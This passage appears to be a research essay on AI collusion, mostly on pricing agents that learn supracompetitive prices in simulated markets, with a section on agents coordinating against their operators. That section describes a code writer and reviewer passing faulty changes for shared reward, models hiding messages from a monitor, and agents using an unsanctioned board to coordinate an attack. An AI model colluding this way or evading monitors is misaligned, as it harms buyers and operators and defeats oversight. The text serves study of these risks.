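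*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "collusion" for unwanted cooperation, and distinguishes it from miscoordination and conflict, which are failures to cooperate. It notes that the word has no universal definition but generally refers to secretive cooperation at other people's expense, often in breach of laws, rules or ethical standards.

AI collusion may lack some of these features. A simple trading program may have no intention to collude, and existing laws may not cover what it does. Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't, but this distinction may not hold for agents that communicate very differently from us. AI agents might also collude when their interests coincide. Two agents with the same unwanted goal have no conflict to overcome, unlike the two water sellers, who would each like to undercut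 the other.

Some researchers use "collusion" more broadly, for any arrangement in which part of a group cooperates and others may suffer for it. By that definition, the two firms whose lorry convoy slightly slows other traffic are colluding, and so are hunters who work together to kill a mammoth, if the mammoth's interests count. Under the definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the convoy is collusion only if it is unwanted. This raises the question of whose wishes matter, since the owners of the two water firms want the cartel but their customers don't.

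### Whether broad gains in competence are beneficial

Dafoe and colleagues believe that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They call this the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, and support it with two theoretical arguments and one from history.

They say that the direct effect of cooperation is to benefit those who cooperate, and they treat harm to outsiders as a second-order effect. They think it plausible that the direct gains will often outweigh this harm when many people become more competent. But the second-order effect can be the larger one, as in the water market, where the direct effect is +4 and the effect on outsiders is −14. Suppose that a new skill leads either to cartels like this one or to harmless ventures that gain the partners 4. Total welfare then rises on average only if more than about 71% of the skill's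 uses are harmless.

Requiring that gains be widely distributed makes the argument much stronger. Suppose the buyers can also negotiate as a group, and they offer the sellers a total of 36 to supply as much water as anyone wants. The buyers would take 12 units, worth 72 to them, leaving them 36 after paying. Each seller would earn 18, as much as in the cartel, and the buyers would be better off than under either the cartel or ordinary competition.

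However, the two sellers need only persuade each other, while thousands of buyers would be in a public goods game, in which each would rather let the others pay. If everyone's negotiating software improved equally, the sellers might agree long before the buyers could. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the strength of their argument depends on the social context and the kind of competence, and call this an important open question.

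Dafoe and colleagues' other theoretical argument is that when everyone gets better at coercing others, the gains tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train may remain evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. This may be true of robbers and travellers, but a cartel doesn't need to coerce its customers. It harms them because the sellers' cooperative skills add up. They also argue that destructive abilities can cancel out through deterrence, since leaders with nuclear weapons have moderated their aggression towards one another. In a cartel, deterrence contributes to the harm, because each seller keeps its price high for fear of retaliation.

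The historical argument is that large cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have been more effective than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. This is evidence that such structures survive and grow, but weaker evidence that they benefit everyone they affect. A state that conquers its neighbours becomes larger whether or not the neighbours are better off. Dafoe and colleagues themselves say that competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions to larger structures. A full account of welfare would have to include the groups that lost.

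They also ask which abilities are more useful for cooperation than for coercion, and suggest that commitments by several parties, such as legal contracts, may be safer than commitments by one. This distinction would help to separate a trader from a robber, whose threat is a commitment by one party, but not a joint venture from a cartel, since both rest on mutual commitments.

### Agreement, punishment and price

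Under competition law, illegal collusion requires an agreement between firms or a concerted practice, which is looser coordination without a formal agreement. If the managers of the two water firms met and agreed on 3 units each, a record of the meeting would be evidence against them, even if both then broke the agreement.

Economists look instead at the firms' strategies, and say that firms collude if a scheme of rewards and punishments keeps prices high. While its rival brings 3 units, a water seller can earn 20.25 in a single period by bringing 4.5. But if it expects the rival to respond by competing forever, it can expect to earn 16 in every later period instead of 18, so it does better to bring only 3 units as long as its discount factor is above about 0.53. The firms can reach this outcome without communicating.

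A high price alone does not establish either kind of collusion. If each unit cost 3 to produce, two firms acting separately would each sell 3 units and the price would be 6, the same as in the cartel with no costs. An investigator who saw only prices and quantities could not tell the two markets apart.

Many researchers who study pricing programs nevertheless define collusion by its result. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use the term for "supracompetitive outcomes" that learning algorithms produce without human design. A supracompetitive price is one above the Nash equilibrium of a single round. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes such results more cautiously as "collusive-like". The three tests can give different answers:

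| Case | Agreement? | Punishment scheme? | Price above the competitive level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers agree to restrict supply, and a threat of retaliation keeps them to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers agree, but both cheat immediately | Yes | No | No |
| Two programs learn to answer price cuts with price cuts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two programs settle on high prices without responding to each other | No | No | Yes |

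Programs that learn to keep prices high may be colluding in the economic sense even when a lawyer can find no agreement. Fish and colleagues quote a 2020 warning by Klein that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute, because a firm may not know what strategy its program has learned.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

The best-known early evidence of algorithmic collusion comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward from each action and updates the estimates with experience. They consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. Their strategies included a limited period of punishment followed by what Calvano and colleagues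 call a "gradual return to cooperation". The result held when costs or demand differed between firms, when the number of firms changed, and under various kinds of uncertainty.

This meets the economist's test, and "cooperation" here means keeping prices high. But Fish and colleagues point out that such programs need long, costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit, so firms might not want to use them.

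Other learning methods often lead to competitive prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning programs in every possible pairing, in a market where all buyers choose the cheapest seller. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive range. One exception was a pair of programs using UCB, a method that favours options that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. Their price stayed at 93% of the distance from cost to the highest price allowed. These programs learn only from their own profits, not from the rival's price, so the high price is not good evidence of a punishment scheme.

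Even the competitive result offers buyers limited reassurance, because it can take so long to reach. When neither program could use the rival's price to calculate what other prices would have earned, pairs took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle in the competitive range, which is nearly seventy years for a shop that changes its price once an hour.

Evidence also comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a 2020 working paper that found adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published version found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the algorithms. If the algorithms had merely predicted demand better, a station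 that adopted one alone should have benefited too. The pattern therefore suggests that the algorithms affected how stations responded to one another, but margins alone don't show whether the algorithms punished price cuts.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without special training, which is one of the practical obstacles to using Q-learning. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. In each period, each model saw recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits, wrote down plans for its next turn, and set a price. The instructions told the models to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or a price war. The models could communicate only through their prices.

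Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to supracompetitive prices, but prices were higher under the profit-focused instructions and sometimes exceeded what a monopolist would charge. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions:

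| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of one round | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, instructions that mention undercutting | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused instructions | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Both firms under one monopolist | 1.92 | 33.75 |

GPT-5.2's average price was about 71% of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price, though its median price of 1.72 was only a little over halfway. So the tendency to price above equilibrium did not disappear as models became more capable.

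The evidence for a punishment scheme is less clear. Under the profit-focused instructions, a firm whose competitor had cut its price by 10 cents charged about 1 cent less in the next period. Including later effects, the total response was about 2 cents. Under the other instructions, it was about 0.3 cents. These figures are averages over ordinary price movements, so they may understate the models' response to a large cut. Still, such mild responses alone seem unlikely to make undercutting unprofitable.

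Fish and colleagues have better evidence that the models priced to avoid a price war. They returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When the inserted plan was to undercut the competitor, prices fell by 0.038. The plans therefore affected behaviour, but both changes are small compared with a monopolist's markup of 0.92. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

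Sellers can also restrict competition by dividing markets between them, without holding back in the markets they keep. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes language models that did this when choosing quantities of several goods, and calls it "cooperative behavior". If our two firms sold water in two identical towns, they would earn 32 each by competing in both. If each took one town and left the other to its rival, they would earn 36 each, and buyers in both towns would pay the cartel price.

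### How much depends on the set-up

Most of these experiments pair similar agents, but real competitors may use different models, data and instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when the agents differ, using the open model DeepSeek-R1 and instructions that made some agents patient and others concerned only with immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
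| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% or 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

(The Q-learning program gave 2% when it had stopped learning and 8% when it was still adapting.)

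Most of this fits the theory of repeated games. If one water seller has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the threat of permanent competition won't stop the impatient one from undercutting. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a cut. But differences between sellers don't always help buyers. When the models differed in size, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed high.

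Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, but prices in several of their mixed pairs were still well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also found prices above that level when the two firms' instructions differed. The two papers appear to disagree about the effect of patience. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without this instruction. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted pairs charged roughly the competitive price. The instructions were not equivalent, since a model can prefer earlier profits and still care a great deal about the future.

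Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. Agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose one price each period kept prices high, even though all the buyers went to the cheapest seller. Agents that saw summaries and occasionally set probabilities for different prices moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. When the two types met, one sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. This cycle harms buyers, but it doesn't look much like the stable agreement a cartel investigator might expect.

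All these results come from simplified markets, and Fish and colleagues note that theirs leaves out many real-world complexities. A real market could be worse for buyers in some respects, because sellers' agents may be able to exchange messages. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models were able to communicate and did so to collude.

### What enforcers can act on

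Enforcers can look for conduct that makes coordination easier instead of trying to prove that two programs reached an agreement. In its case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, the US Justice Department objected to competitors sharing information. Keppo and colleagues found that the price increase fell from 22% to 7% with unequal data, and they regard this as support for that approach. They also suggest that authorities reviewing a merger should consider whether it would make firms' pricing objectives more alike.

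American officials have warned that firms remain responsible for their software. Keppo and colleagues report that a senior Justice Department official spoke in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Fish and colleagues quote another, Daniel Glad, as saying in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." These statements are not court decisions, and they don't settle whether learned pricing without any agreement is illegal.

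A well-meaning firm also has difficulty checking its own program. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not, although the same family of models had kept prices high in their experiments. An instruction that looks harmless can raise prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to look beyond the model and its instructions, for example at the market information the agent receives. They avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because of its legal connotations.

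### Agents that coordinate against their operators

In a cartel, the sellers' owners benefit and their customers lose. AI agents can also coordinate in ways that harm their own operators.

Suppose a company uses one program to write code and another to review it, and gives each 1 point for every change that passes review. If the reviewer approves a faulty change, both programs gain a point and the company loses 5. A researcher who measured only the programs' joint reward would record this as successful cooperation.

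Counting principals instead of agents solves this problem, because the company is the only principal and it has lost. The same change would not exclude the cartel, because its principals are the two firms' owners.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that many proposals for making AI safe rely on agents not cooperating with each other. Some, for example, use one model to supervise another, which would be unreliable if the two could collude. Restricting agents to ordinary language may not prevent collusion. The report describes an experiment in which one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another model to decode, while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the less capable GPT-3.5, though both models are now old. Success rates rose when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that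 the monitor lacked.

Such coordination has also happened outside planned experiments on collusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on another company.

### Whether to build outsiders into the definition

One remedy is to count an arrangement as cooperation only if it improves the combined welfare of everyone affected. The cartel would then not count as cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly defines cooperative capabilities by their effect on social welfare.

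However, this makes the classification depend on facts that the parties may not know. Suppose each unit of bottled water causes pollution that costs other people 6. Total welfare is then 64 − 48 = 16 when the firms compete and 54 − 36 = 18 when they form a cartel. The firms' conduct and motives are the same as before, but the cartel now counts as cooperation because it happens to reduce pollution.

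Strangely, the welfare test also counts cheating on a cartel as cooperation when the cheating raises total welfare. Without the pollution, a cartel member that secretly brings 4 units instead of 3 raises total welfare from 54 to 59.5, although it acts purely for its own profit and reduces its partner's profit by 3.

The Foundation's wording avoids some of these difficulties because it applies to capabilities across many environments, not to single acts. But an ability can meet this definition by being beneficial on average and still be harmful in a particular use. For example, the ability to tell when a partner has broken an agreement could help fishers protect a lake or help a cartel catch members who cut prices.

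The other remedy is to keep the definition neutral and judge separately whether the cooperation is desirable, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* does. This fits how pricing researchers already use the word, and it makes clear that a joint venture and a cartel require much the same skills. It also lets a researcher identify cooperation without first estimating the welfare of everyone it might affect.

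Calling agents' behaviour "cooperative" makes it sound like an improvement, so developers may not check whether it harms people outside the agreement. For example, a developer who trains agents to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 20, 18, 16 and 15 may be training them to restrict supply without realising it, because the payoff table doesn't include buyers.

On balance, the neutral definition is better for describing what agents do, provided that researchers report the effect on outsiders as well as the participants' gain. For the water cartel, they would report +4 for the sellers and −14 for the buyers. If they could not estimate the buyers' loss, they could at least say who the buyers are and that the measure leaves them out.
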